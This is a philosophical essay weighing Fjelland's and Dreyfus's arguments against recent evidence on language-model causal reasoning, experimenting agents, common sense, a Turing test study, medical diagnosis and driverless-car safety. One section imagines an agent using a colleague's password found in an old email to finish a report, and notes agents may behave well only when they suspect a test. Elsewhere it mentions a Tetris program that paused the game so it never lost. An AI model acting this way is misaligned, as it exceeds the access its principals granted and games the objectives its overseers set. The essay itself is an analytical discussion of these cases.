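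Clarke and colleagues do not think this progress shows causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical method, on surface features such as question length, certain phrases and which of the first two probabilities was larger. It got 87% right. For one type of question, the answer depended only on whether the wording was "affects" or "does not affect". CLadder examples have been public for three years, so language models may have learned the same patterns.

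They also removed all the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate. Accuracy fell, but the models still did 11 to 21 percentage points better than chance. In another question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made GPT-5.2 go from almost always right to almost always wrong.

This is strong evidence that the models rely partly on patterns, but not that they rely only on patterns. In one group of counterfactual questions, the random forest got 49% right, about chance, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94%. The patterns the forest used cannot explain that gap. Clarke and colleagues found further evidence against the models in CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions with abstract names. The models scored about 50% there, including every OpenAI model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6, but the random forest, trained only on CLadder, got 79%. This odd result raises doubts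 about the test as well as the models.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt, who work at Google DeepMind, proved that under certain conditions correlations are not enough for good decisions. If they were enough, a system might answer causal questions badly and still act well.

They consider an agent that observes some of its surroundings, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the surroundings. Its regret, δ, is how much worse it does on average than the best possible agent:

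δ = E[U | best rule] − E[U | agent's rule]

Here U is the payoff, E means the average, and a rule is a way of choosing a decision based on what the agent observes. A shift is an intervention on the surroundings, such as fixing a variable at one value, either always or with a given probability. The agent receives a description of each shift but cannot retrain.

The proof has three main assumptions. The first is that the decision does not affect the things the payoff depends on, which is true of a forecast or a diagnosis but not of most actions. The second is that the best decision depends on how likely different circumstances are. The third rules out a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable never changes the average payoff.

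Under these assumptions, if an agent has no regret after any possible shift, its decisions contain a complete causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including which variables directly cause which others and with what probabilities. If its regret is small, its decisions contain an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to keep regret small.

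The flu example shows roughly how the proof works. A program has to decide each winter week whether a clinic should book extra nurses. It earns 1 point if it books them and flu rises, or if it does not book them and flu does not rise, and 0 otherwise. The best rule is to book whenever the chance of a rise is above one half, so the program books in winter, when the chance is 0.6. Now suppose we tell the program that a vaccine will prevent any rise in a random share r of the weeks. The chance falls to 0.6 × (1 − r), and the program should stop booking when r reaches 1/6. An observer who sees it switch at 1/6 can calculate its estimate of the chance of a rise in winter as 0.5 / (1 − 1/6) = 0.6. If it still switches at 1/6 when someone has raised searches by hand, the observer can conclude that the program does not treat searches as a cause of flu. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer can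 recover the whole model in this way, even for variables that the agent never observes.

The theorem supports Pearl and Fjelland against big-data enthusiasts, because an agent that copes with every shift needs to know causes. It also resolves Fjelland's objection to Pearl about models, since an approximate model is enough for good decisions. But it does not support Fjelland's conclusion, because it holds regardless of what the agent is made of or how it learned. If a computer without a body adapted well to all these shifts, the theorem would imply that it had learned the causes. If it could not learn them, it would fail after some shift, and we could observe the failure.

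Richens and Everitt confirm that passive data are often insufficient to identify causes. If the training data cover only two variables in one set of circumstances, they generally do not settle which variable is the cause, and no amount of training can change that. More varied data can settle it, including data from experiments by other people. People learn most causes outside their own experience in this way too. For example, most people who know that smoking causes cancer have not studied it themselves.

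The theorem applies fully only to an agent that can handle every shift, and no person can do that either. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer shifts must still have learned some causal knowledge, but less.

### Agents that run experiments

Fjelland's claim that computers cannot intervene is easy to test now that developers let language models act as agents that run programs and choose experiments. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulation of the tests in which companies show different versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors. An agent was charged a small amount to observe some cases and more to run an experiment, in which it set chosen variables to different values in two groups. It had to name the direct causes of an outcome and estimate the strength of each. The variables had random strings for names, so agents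 could not rely on recalled knowledge about them.

A good experiment has to separate direct causes from indirect ones. If X changes W, and W changes the outcome, then changing X alone will change the outcome even though X is not a direct cause. An agent can detect this by changing X while holding W fixed, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment.

Liu and colleagues ran 13 models on the task 6,727 times in all. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and named exactly the right causes in every case. Two other models that also ran them unprompted did so in only 60% and 53% of cases, and many models hardly ever ran them. In the simpler version of the task, Liu and colleagues traced 94.4% of the errors to poor choice of experiments rather than poor reasoning about the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when they gave it the results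 of controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the experiments were uncontrolled.

The weaker agents could intervene but chose their interventions badly. Instructions helped, as they do with schoolchildren, who also have to learn to change one thing at a time. After receiving a five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran about three to five per task and found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases.

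Other experiments support Fjelland's view that intervention matters. Yang and colleagues asked agents to predict a crystal's frequency and to describe in a diagram which properties caused which. In one setting, GPT-5.2 predicted 92% of frequencies correctly from observations alone, but its causal diagrams had an F1 score of only 0.47 out of 1. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80%, but its diagrams scored 0.80. Correlations were enough for prediction, as they were for Google at first. The smaller GPT-5-mini predicted better when given well-chosen experiments than when it chose its own, but its diagrams got worse. Choosing the experiments therefore seems to help an agent learn from them, though this result comes from one small model.

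Language models are not always the best programs for such work. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave agents a limited number of interventions and scored the causal diagrams they produced. A classical algorithm for finding causes, with a simple rule for choosing interventions, scored 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. Random diagrams scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. This result counts against language models but does not support Fjelland, because the classical algorithm is also a computer program without a body.

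An agent can also intervene outside a simulation, which matters because a defender of Fjelland could object that a simulation is not the world. An agent that changes a line in a program, runs the program again and compares the results has intervened on a real thing, as has software that shows two versions of a web page to real visitors. Liu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Daniil Boiko and colleagues in which a language model planned and carried out chemical experiments. Intervention requires a way to change things and observe the result, and a body is only one way of doing both. A scientist who cannot move can run an experiment by instructing an assistant.

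The objection is stronger if it concerns what the simulations leave out. In these tests, the researchers had already listed the variables. Liu and colleagues also made every variable visible, and they point out that many real problems have hidden causes. Snow had no list of variables. Nobody yet knew that bacteria cause disease, and he had to suspect the water before he could compare the companies that supplied it.

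## Judging a whole situation

Dreyfus held that people take in a situation as a whole, and the facts that matter stand out to them. Snow did this when he suspected the water, and Dreyfus thought people do it all day without noticing. If Dreyfus was right, good judgement takes more than adding up facts, because a single fact can change what all the others mean.

### A psychiatrist, a pause and a coffee mug

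Fjelland illustrates this with a story by the American writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled and hard-working psychiatrist has a waiting room full of patients. Some are nearly hysterical, and others have suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or terrible nightmares. Some are going mad with the thought that people are watching them and mean to hurt them. The psychiatrist listens carefully and does his best, but all his patients seem to get worse. Roszak then reveals that the office is in Buchenwald and the patients are prisoners in the concentration camp.

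The address changes the meaning of every symptom. The fear of being watched, which looked like a delusion, turns out to be accurate. The psychiatrist had seemed admirably diligent, but his diligence now looks almost grotesque because nothing he can offer in his office affects what is wrong with these people.

The story shows that context matters, but it is weaker evidence that only a being with a body can take context into account. Roszak's readers have bodies and childhoods, and they misjudge the patients until he gives them the address. After that, most of them rely on what they have read or heard about the camps, and language models have trained on much of the same testimony. Fjelland says that we understand the prisoners to some degree because we too are in the world. Ordinary experience of fear and hunger probably does add something to the testimony, but he gives no example of a judgement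 about the patients that we could not make from testimony alone.

It is harder to realise that the address is worth asking about. Fjelland's example of a pause in conversation, which he took from Landgrebe and Smith, involves the same difficulty. The right length for the pause depends on the occasion and on details such as whether the other person has just glanced at his phone. The speaker has to notice the glance without a list of things to watch for.

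*Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a New Atlantis essay on a 2021 book by the computer scientist Erik Larson, gives a more everyday example. The essayist knows countless things about the coffee mug on his desk, including that it holds enough coffee for one craving and that it weighs less than Saturn. When wind blows through the window, the only fact that matters is that the mug can hold down his papers. He does not even consider the crumbs on the table. A chatbot can suggest the mug if someone describes the desk, the papers and the wind to it, but that person has already picked out most of what matters.

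### More than reaching a goal

In *Where lies the grail?*, the philosophers Hasselberger and Lott (2023) try to say what this kind of judgement consists of. They leave open whether a machine could have it. They care whether a machine can engage in the same sort of intelligent activity, and do not require it to work as a brain does.

They reject what they call the Swiss Army knife picture, in which human intelligence is a large collection of separate skills. A machine with a thousand skills would still have to judge which ones a situation calls for and how to combine and order them. Even stopping to give a stranger directions on a busy street takes this kind of judgement, which is not another skill of the same sort as chess.

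Their main example is making an omelette. Someone who does this intelligently knows what she is doing and can tell how it is going. She chooses means that work, so she uses eggs and not nine-volt batteries. Her means also have to suit the situation. She could sell her wedding ring to buy eggs, but she will not think of doing so unless she is desperate. Finally, she knows that an omelette is a good idea now because it is breakfast time, she is hungry and there are eggs in the fridge.

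A man who goes on cooking while the fire alarm sounds and his house burns down may still make an excellent omelette. He is good at what Hasselberger and Lott call "efficient task-completion", which is bringing about the result that defines success in a task, considered apart from everything else. He lacks what they call "intelligent engagement in activity", which is deciding when, where, how and why to do something in view of the rest of the situation and the other things one could do. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, resembles him, since it would go on playing superbly if its data centre were burning. Hasselberger and Lott also mention a program that was supposed to master Tetris and learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

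Hasselberger and Lott think a system needs more than practice on rare events to judge a situation like the fire, though AI researchers might treat the fire as one more such event, like something unusual in traffic. A system could learn to stop cooking whenever it detects smoke and still have no sense of how much an omelette matters compared with other things. On their view, a person's situation also includes her continuing commitments. Whether now is a good time for a walk with your grandmother depends on the weather, your friendship with her and what else is going on in your life.

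Many human goals are also vague at the start. A host who wants to give a good party has to work out what would make it good for these guests, and this is a large part of hosting well. Chess players don't have to work out their goal, because the rules define checkmate before the game starts.

The man in the burning kitchen might correctly predict that the house will burn down, but he is wrong about what matters. Hasselberger and Lott therefore object to the common view that common sense is a kind of everyday physics and psychology, which tells us how things and people will behave. They think common sense includes judging what is worth doing, and that it differs only in degree from practical wisdom, Aristotle's phronesis.

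Much of the dispute over machines and common sense comes from using one phrase for different things. Bauer (2024), in *AI with Common Sense*, distinguishes eight meanings. One is knowledge that everyone shares, which he thinks most AI research has worked on. Another is a kind of judgement between pure intuition and formal reasoning. Bauer points out that when several formal models fit a problem, a person must at some point choose between them, because no formal model determines the choice. This is close to Dreyfus's regress of rules. Bauer also warns against defining common sense as whatever AI can do. Häggström criticised the opposite habit of using the phrase for whatever AI still cannot do.

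### Measuring judgement by its results

An engineer could reply that good judgement affects what someone does, and that researchers can observe what a machine does. Hasselberger and Lott should accept this limited point, because they care about performance, not the mechanism behind it.

Ordinary scores would be a poor measure, though. Suppose a fire breaks out during one omelette in a thousand. A system that never stops cooking then does the right thing 99.9% of the time. To find the fault, researchers need pairs of situations that differ in a single fact. They can then estimate two probabilities:

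h = P(the system changes what it does | the new fact matters)

f = P(the system changes what it does | the new fact does not matter)

The man in the kitchen has h = 0 and f = 0, while a nervous cook who runs into the street whenever the toast burns has h = 1 and f = 1. So h − f is 0 for both, and it is close to 1 only for someone who responds to the right facts. The word problems about kiwis measured something like f, since the extra clause should not have changed the answer.

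This method still depends on somebody deciding which facts matter. Everyone agrees that a fire matters, but sensible people disagree about whether a worker should miss a deadline to comfort a friend, and in such cases the score measures agreement with the people who wrote the answers. Hasselberger and Lott would add that results do not show whether a system values anything. A car that beeps when a passenger has not fastened her seat belt acts in accordance with the value of safety, but nobody thinks the car cares about her. They hold that people value each thing in relation to other things, as part of a life they are leading.

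That may be a point about what deserves the name "intelligence", which no experiment will settle. It may instead be a prediction that a system without a life of its own will keep missing what matters in other people's lives. The prediction is the useful reading for testing Fjelland's argument. For example, an assistant who manages someone else's diary has to weigh commitments that are not her own, and researchers could compare how well a person and a program do this.

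### Conversation after Mitsuku

Fjelland's own test was his conversation with Mitsuku about shaking hands. Later, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which one was human.

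GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa received one of two sets of instructions. The short version told the program to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied background such as recent news. The longer version added the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves out full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human.

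| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona, which people wrote, doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for human. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. They think it doesn't matter whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, because developers could train a model to behave that way by default. That seems right for the Turing test, but the distinction matters more for situational judgement, because someone had to work out what sort of person would be believable in a short chat with a stranger. The researchers supplied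 that insight about the situation, much as Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted their program's operations by hand.

They also supplied the pauses. Software held back each message for a time that depended on its length:

delay ≈ 1 + 0.3n + 0.03m + t seconds

n is the number of characters in the reply, m is the number in the message it answers, and t is a random amount of thinking time. A 20-character reply to a 40-character question therefore took about 8.2 seconds plus t. The software also varied the two rates slightly at random. The formula ignored whether the question was painful or funny, yet interrogators still picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real person. So a crude rule can be good enough for pauses in a typed chat between strangers, where everyone expects uneven delays. Landgrebe and Smith had dinners and arguments in mind, and nobody has shown that such a rule would work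 there.

The interrogators' methods count more directly against Fjelland. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, as were those about the weather, although on Fjelland's account questions about human life should expose a program that has never lived one. Interrogators did best when they said something strange or tried to override the program's instructions. Fjelland's handshake question is rather strange, so it fits one of the more effective methods.

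The result is still only modest evidence of judgement. The median game had eight messages, and interrogators can learn little from five-word answers. ELIZA, which follows a few simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, partly because some interrogators thought an AI would never be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a program seems rather than how intelligent it is. They also argue that tricks of style cannot explain the whole result, since GPT-4.5 had to seem more human than a real person to win a game. The result refutes Fjelland's prediction about the Turing test, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-4.5 would notice the phone at dinner.

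### Hard diagnoses

Fjelland uses medicine as his example of a field in which the whole situation counts and machines had disappointed. After Watson won *Jeopardy!*, IBM announced that it would become a super-doctor. With access to every textbook, journal article, drug list and patient record, it was supposed to diagnose better than any human doctor. By 2019 IBM had closed some of the projects, others had failed badly, and only assistants for routine tasks remained. Fjelland quotes a journalist's explanation that machines do not learn the way doctors work. In Bauer's terms, IBM had a lot of knowledge but too little judgement about how to use it.

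In October 2026 Microsoft AI announced MAI-DxO, a system that did far better (*Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). It works through a case in steps, as a doctor does, and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order before it settles on a diagnosis. According to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, several AI "doctors" each propose a diagnosis, then debate and check one another's proposals. The researchers tested the system on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on cases from US emergency admissions.

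| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and internet search, 22% without |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

According to The New Atlantis, Larson's book treats abduction, the leap from puzzling details to a hypothesis that would explain them, as the centre of all intelligence. His example is Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin, who concludes from a bloody razor, a body in a chimney and a strange voice that the murderer was an orangutan. Larson argued that machine learning finds regularities and that nobody knew how to make a machine do abduction. Diagnosing a very rare illness from scattered findings is a very clear case of abduction. MAI-DxO found the correct diagnosis more than twice as often as the physicians did, which is strong evidence against Larson's claim.

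The Microsoft study is weaker evidence about judging a whole situation. The cases were simulated, and according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study did not establish what would happen to patients. The comparison also slightly favors the machine. 박 reports a criticism from TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas in a real hospital such cases go to specialists or teams. Microsoft has arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to run a study of real patients.

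A real patient may leave out the important fact, or mention it only when leaving. In a simulated case, the fact is in the file, because the file describes an illness doctors have already identified. The system still has to ask for it, which IBM's plan did not require, and choosing the next question well is part of good judgement.

MAI-DxO also weighs what a test is likely to reveal against its price. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a patient has a dangerous infection, and that missing it would be as bad as losing $5,000. Sending the patient home then has an expected loss of 0.2 × $5,000, or $1,000, so a $200 test that would show whether the patient has the infection is worth ordering. If the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is $100 and the test is not worth it. A computer can do this calculation better than a tired doctor can. But someone has to decide that missing the infection is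 as bad as losing $5,000, and skill at diagnosis doesn't supply that figure. Hasselberger and Lott would say that this decision requires common sense.

Roszak's psychiatrist may also have been an excellent diagnostician, but he wrongly assumed that his patients needed a diagnosis. Every case in Microsoft's study needed one, so the study could not test whether the system would notice when a patient needs something else.

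### Effective means that nobody authorised

A language model that acts as an agent has to judge both whether a method will work and whether the people it works for would allow it. The wedding ring example illustrates the second judgment. Similarly, a competent office worker who needs a locked file does not use the password on a colleague's desk, and seldom needs a rule against it.

Suppose a company asks an agent to finish a sales report by evening. The figures are in a locked file, and while looking for them the agent finds a colleague's password in an old email. Using the password would be the quickest way to finish the report, and nothing in the instructions forbids it.

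If someone asked the agent separately whether it is acceptable to use a colleague's password without permission, it would very probably say no, because people have written a great deal about such things. That answer would show that the agent has the relevant knowledge in some form, but not that the knowledge affects what it does during a task.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus had noticed a gap of this kind in people. They found that people's answers about how they would act in a described conversation were unreliable. They thought this was because skilled social behaviour depends on being involved in the situation, and a description does not involve us. They made an exception for beginners in cognitive fields, who usually do what they say they would do because they follow the same rules when answering as when acting.

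The Dreyfus brothers were thinking of people who cope well in real conversations but describe their coping badly. An agent that condemned the use of the password and then used it would have the opposite problem, giving good answers but acting badly. It would be more like a person who knows that something is wrong but does it anyway because she is intent on finishing a job. Aristotle would not have credited her with phronesis, even if her opinions were good.

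Such a gap could plausibly arise because a direct question about the password draws the model's attention to whether it has permission to use it, while a long task fills the model's input with the goal and the obstacles to reaching it. Good behaviour can also be misleading, since an agent might leave the password alone only because it suspects a test.

Researchers therefore cannot safely infer how an agent will act from what it says it would do. They have to watch it act in situations it takes to be real. A model could score 100% on written dilemmas and might still keep cooking when the alarm sounds.

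### Work that is hard to check

MAI-DxO's results suggest that AI systems are becoming good at judging what evidence to gather once someone has set the question. Counting the tasks a system completes leaves out someone's earlier judgement that the tasks are worth doing and that a machine might manage them. Hasselberger and Lott would count that judgement as the more intelligent part of the work.

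Models are also harder to train for such decisions, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable sign of success. A proof checker gives one within minutes. A party has no such sign, because what counts as success depends partly on what the host makes of the occasion. Developers can ask people to rate a model's answers, but someone rating a party plan can't see how the party would go. Guests could tell developers more, but only after the event and one party at a time. Human hosts get equally slow feedback, yet many improve after a few dozen parties.

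## Bodies, robots and driverless cars

A host attends her own parties. She carries the plates, sees a guest yawn and minds when the evening falls flat, and she has been going to parties since she was a child. On Fjelland's account, she can learn to host well because she is in the world, and a computer is not. He treats being in the world as one requirement, but it contains at least four:

- sensing and moving, so that a system receives information from its surroundings and can act on them
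- learning from the results of its own acts
- having needs and being vulnerable, so that things can go well or badly for the system itself
- growing up in a culture, among people who use money, queue for buses and shake hands

An animal or machine can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A wild rabbit senses, moves, learns from what happens to it and can starve, but it does not grow up in a human culture. A driverless car senses and moves, but nothing is good or bad for it. An argument that intelligence needs a culture therefore does not show that it needs a body.

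### What Dreyfus thought the body was for

Dreyfus began his 1972 chapter on the body with Descartes, who argued that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each action and so could never cope with everything that happens in life. Dreyfus thought computers had weakened this argument, because a computer can be in an astronomical number of states. But he suggested that a computer, or even a brain in a bottle, might still fail in new kinds of situations, because being in a situation might depend on practical activity.

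Dreyfus's argument starts from what people expect when they perceive something. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither at first, and recognises the milk only after finding the right idea of what it might be. So a rough idea of the whole determines what the parts are. Following Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that this idea is the body's readiness to act in a certain way. This readiness carries over from one sense or limb to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface with her hand, her foot or her eyes. He thought a digital computer has to start from definite details and build up the whole by rules.

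Dreyfus called speech recognition the most striking case. Listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds, depending on the meaning they expect. Programs of the time could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns from a few speakers, and Dreyfus thought further progress unlikely. Ordinary phones now take dictation from almost anyone. The networks that do this use the surrounding words to identify a sound, so Dreyfus was right that expectations about the whole matter, but wrong that only a being with a body could have them. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, is similar evidence that a system without a body can transfer what it has learned from one kind of input to another.

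Dreyfus had a stronger argument about movement. Reaching to scratch your back is quite unlike reaching to scratch your ear, although the two places are close together, and a programmer who describes an arm's movements geometrically has to account for such abrupt changes. He repeated a rumour that nobody had yet programmed an elaborate arm, built at MIT by 1965, to move at all. People manage without the geometry, and he suggested how they might do it. Someone waves an arm at random, happens to touch something, and finds that this satisfies a need. She can then repeat whatever she did, using only the principle "Do that again".

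This is close to the idea behind reinforcement learning. Dreyfus presented it as an alternative to what computers do, but it has since become one of the main ways of training them. But in his example a need determines what counts as success, while in a computer the designer usually supplies a number to measure it.

### The robots Dreyfus took seriously

In the 1980s some AI researchers came to share part of Dreyfus's view, and Dreyfus (2007) explained in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* why their work still fell short. Heidegger held that a skilled person responds directly to things, without consulting a mental picture of the world.

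Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT on a similar principle. They checked their sensors instead of keeping an internal map, so they never had to work out which stored facts had gone out of date. Dreyfus called this an important advance. But the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, like ants, and did not learn. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then set out to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was meant to speak, handle objects and protect itself. According to Dreyfus, the project achieved none of its goals and Cog ended up in a museum. His brother Stuart compared such projects to the first monkey to climb a tree, which could claim to be making progress towards a flight to the moon.

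Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi treated a block according to its role at that moment, for example as something to kick, which made it closer to Heidegger than Brooks's robots were. But its responses followed fixed rules, and the programmers had decided in advance what could matter.

Dreyfus had more hope for the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits learn smells. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food, and success strengthens the connections between the brain cells that were active together. When the rabbit meets a similar smell again, activity across the brain's entire smell centre settles into a pattern, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Each class of smell has its own pattern, and learning a new class slightly changes all the other patterns.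 Freeman concluded that the pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, such as something to eat, more than the chemical itself.

To explain how the rabbit then gets the carrot, Dreyfus suggested in a footnote that the model also needed temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The learner estimates how much reward to expect from each situation and watches for changes in the estimate:

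δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the reward expected in the present situation, V(s′) the reward expected in the next one, and r any reward received on the way. If the rabbit expects 0.8 as it approaches a carrot and only 0.3 when it finds the carrot stuck, δ is −0.5, and the rabbit tries something else, such as dragging the carrot. The formula is the same whether r comes from a rabbit's hunger or a line in a computer program, and both the rabbit and the computer can learn from the results of their own actions.

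Freeman had programmed his model on a computer, and Dreyfus thought Freeman might be on the right track. The remaining obstacle was that things are significant to us because of our needs, our size, our ways of moving and our culture. A program would therefore have to include "a model of a body very much like ours", along with its pleasures, pains and cultural background. Dreyfus thought there was no chance that anyone would build this.

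Dreyfus's case had changed since 1972. He now allowed that a computer might respond to significance as an animal does, and he rested his objection on the amount of detail that someone would have to describe. This resembles his old argument about tacit skill, and the same reply applies, because networks can learn from examples what nobody has described. Whether they can also learn from examples what matters to people depends on what the data contain.

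### Driving among pedestrians

Harari suggested that computers might do better than people at work such as driving in a street full of pedestrians, lending money to strangers and negotiating business deals. He thought all three depend on assessing other people's emotions and desires. Fjelland rejects Harari's reasoning. He does not say outright that a computer cannot drive, but driving is a fair test of his own account of how we understand others.

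Driving is also a good test of Dreyfus's objections. Following Wittgenstein, he used traffic as a model of behaviour that is orderly without being fully governed by rules. Traffic regulations forbid some things and require others, but nobody has tried to prescribe every movement of a driver or a pedestrian. *Skillful coping with and through technologies* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) gives driving as one of Dreyfus's examples of expertise, since a skilled driver changes gear without thinking of any rule.

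Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles like this by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
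|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row means that driverless cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain this gap, because with three observed crashes, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8.

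Waymo's researchers built the human baseline from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They left out freeways, because the taxis did not use them in the period compared, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. None of the cities gets much snow, and the researchers could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

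Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, separately compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies must report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars to the US road safety regulator, while human drivers often report nothing. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and excluded about a quarter, for example because a person was driving. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each of the rest, and at least two of the three had to agree. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22%. They could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, and they had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

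A study found that Waymo vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Austin was an exception, as Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes, so the result depends a good deal on which crashes are counted.

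Driverless cars often have nobody inside, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This may explain part of the difference in injuries, but not the difference among people outside the car. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 its baseline predicts.

Rapaport asked whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents than people. Waymo's cars do, on the city streets where they operate. This counts against the idea that a driver needs a childhood and a body like ours to avoid hurting people on a busy street.

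### Attention or judgement

A defender of Fjelland could say that the cars crash less often because they stay attentive, and that they understand pedestrians no better than before. The president of IIHS made a related point when he announced the results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), noting that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted. The human average includes such drivers.

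Suppose that 90 of every 100 human injury crashes come from such lapses and 10 from misjudging a situation. A car with 82% fewer crashes would have 18, and if misjudgement caused all of them, it would crash for that reason almost twice as often as people do. If the split were 70 and 30, it would do so less often than people.

Fjelland's argument needs a comparison between the crash rates of driverless cars and those of sober, attentive human drivers. Waymo has compared its cars with an ideal driver of this kind, but only in studies of how they avoid collisions. It says that it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because no records show how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

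Other evidence suggests that the cars' judgement in ordinary traffic is good. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars were seldom the main cause of a crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Other people's mistakes would therefore cause many of the 18 crashes in the example, and even perfect judgement by the car could not prevent all of these.

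### What the crash rate leaves out

The taxis work under favourable conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. According to the Inquirer, freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, and neither comparison includes them.

Even on city streets, an average crash rate can hide poor performance in unfamiliar situations because they are rare. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 puts a car in a situation unlike anything in its training, and that it has an injury crash once in every 1,000 such miles. Human drivers have one in about 265,000 miles, so the car's injury crash rate in those situations would be about 265 times the average human rate. Yet those crashes would account for only 0.1 of Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Eliminating them would change Waymo's published reduction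 in injury crashes, relative to human drivers, from 82% to about 85%.

Such weaknesses are hard to find directly because the cars rarely meet any one unusual situation. If the fleet had met some odd kind of roadworks 30 times without a crash, that would be weak evidence that the cars could handle them. Cars that crashed in 10% of such encounters would still have a 4% chance of that record (0.9³⁰).

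The average is the right figure for deciding whether to allow the taxis on the road, since it counts the people who get hurt. It is a poor measure of whether the cars understand unfamiliar situations, partly because some failures of understanding never become crashes. In a novel situation, where people fall back on step-by-step reasoning, a driverless car can at least stop. Stopping is often safe, but a car that stops on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance has misjudged the situation even if it hits nothing. Remote staff can also help the car, but mileage figures do not record how often a person solved its problem, and federal crash reports use one code for remote staff whether they control a car or only advise it.

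Some known crashes come closer to what Dreyfus had in mind. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian. Later, another driver's vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, and the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, probably causing further injury. A human driver who had just seen someone thrown under her car would normally know not to move it. The accident changes what matters, much as the address changes what Roszak's patients need. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board was investigating a Waymo car that had struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. This case is harder to interpret because careful human drivers also hit children who run into the road. Teoh and colleagues warn that such prominent crashes may not represent how driverless cars usually fail.

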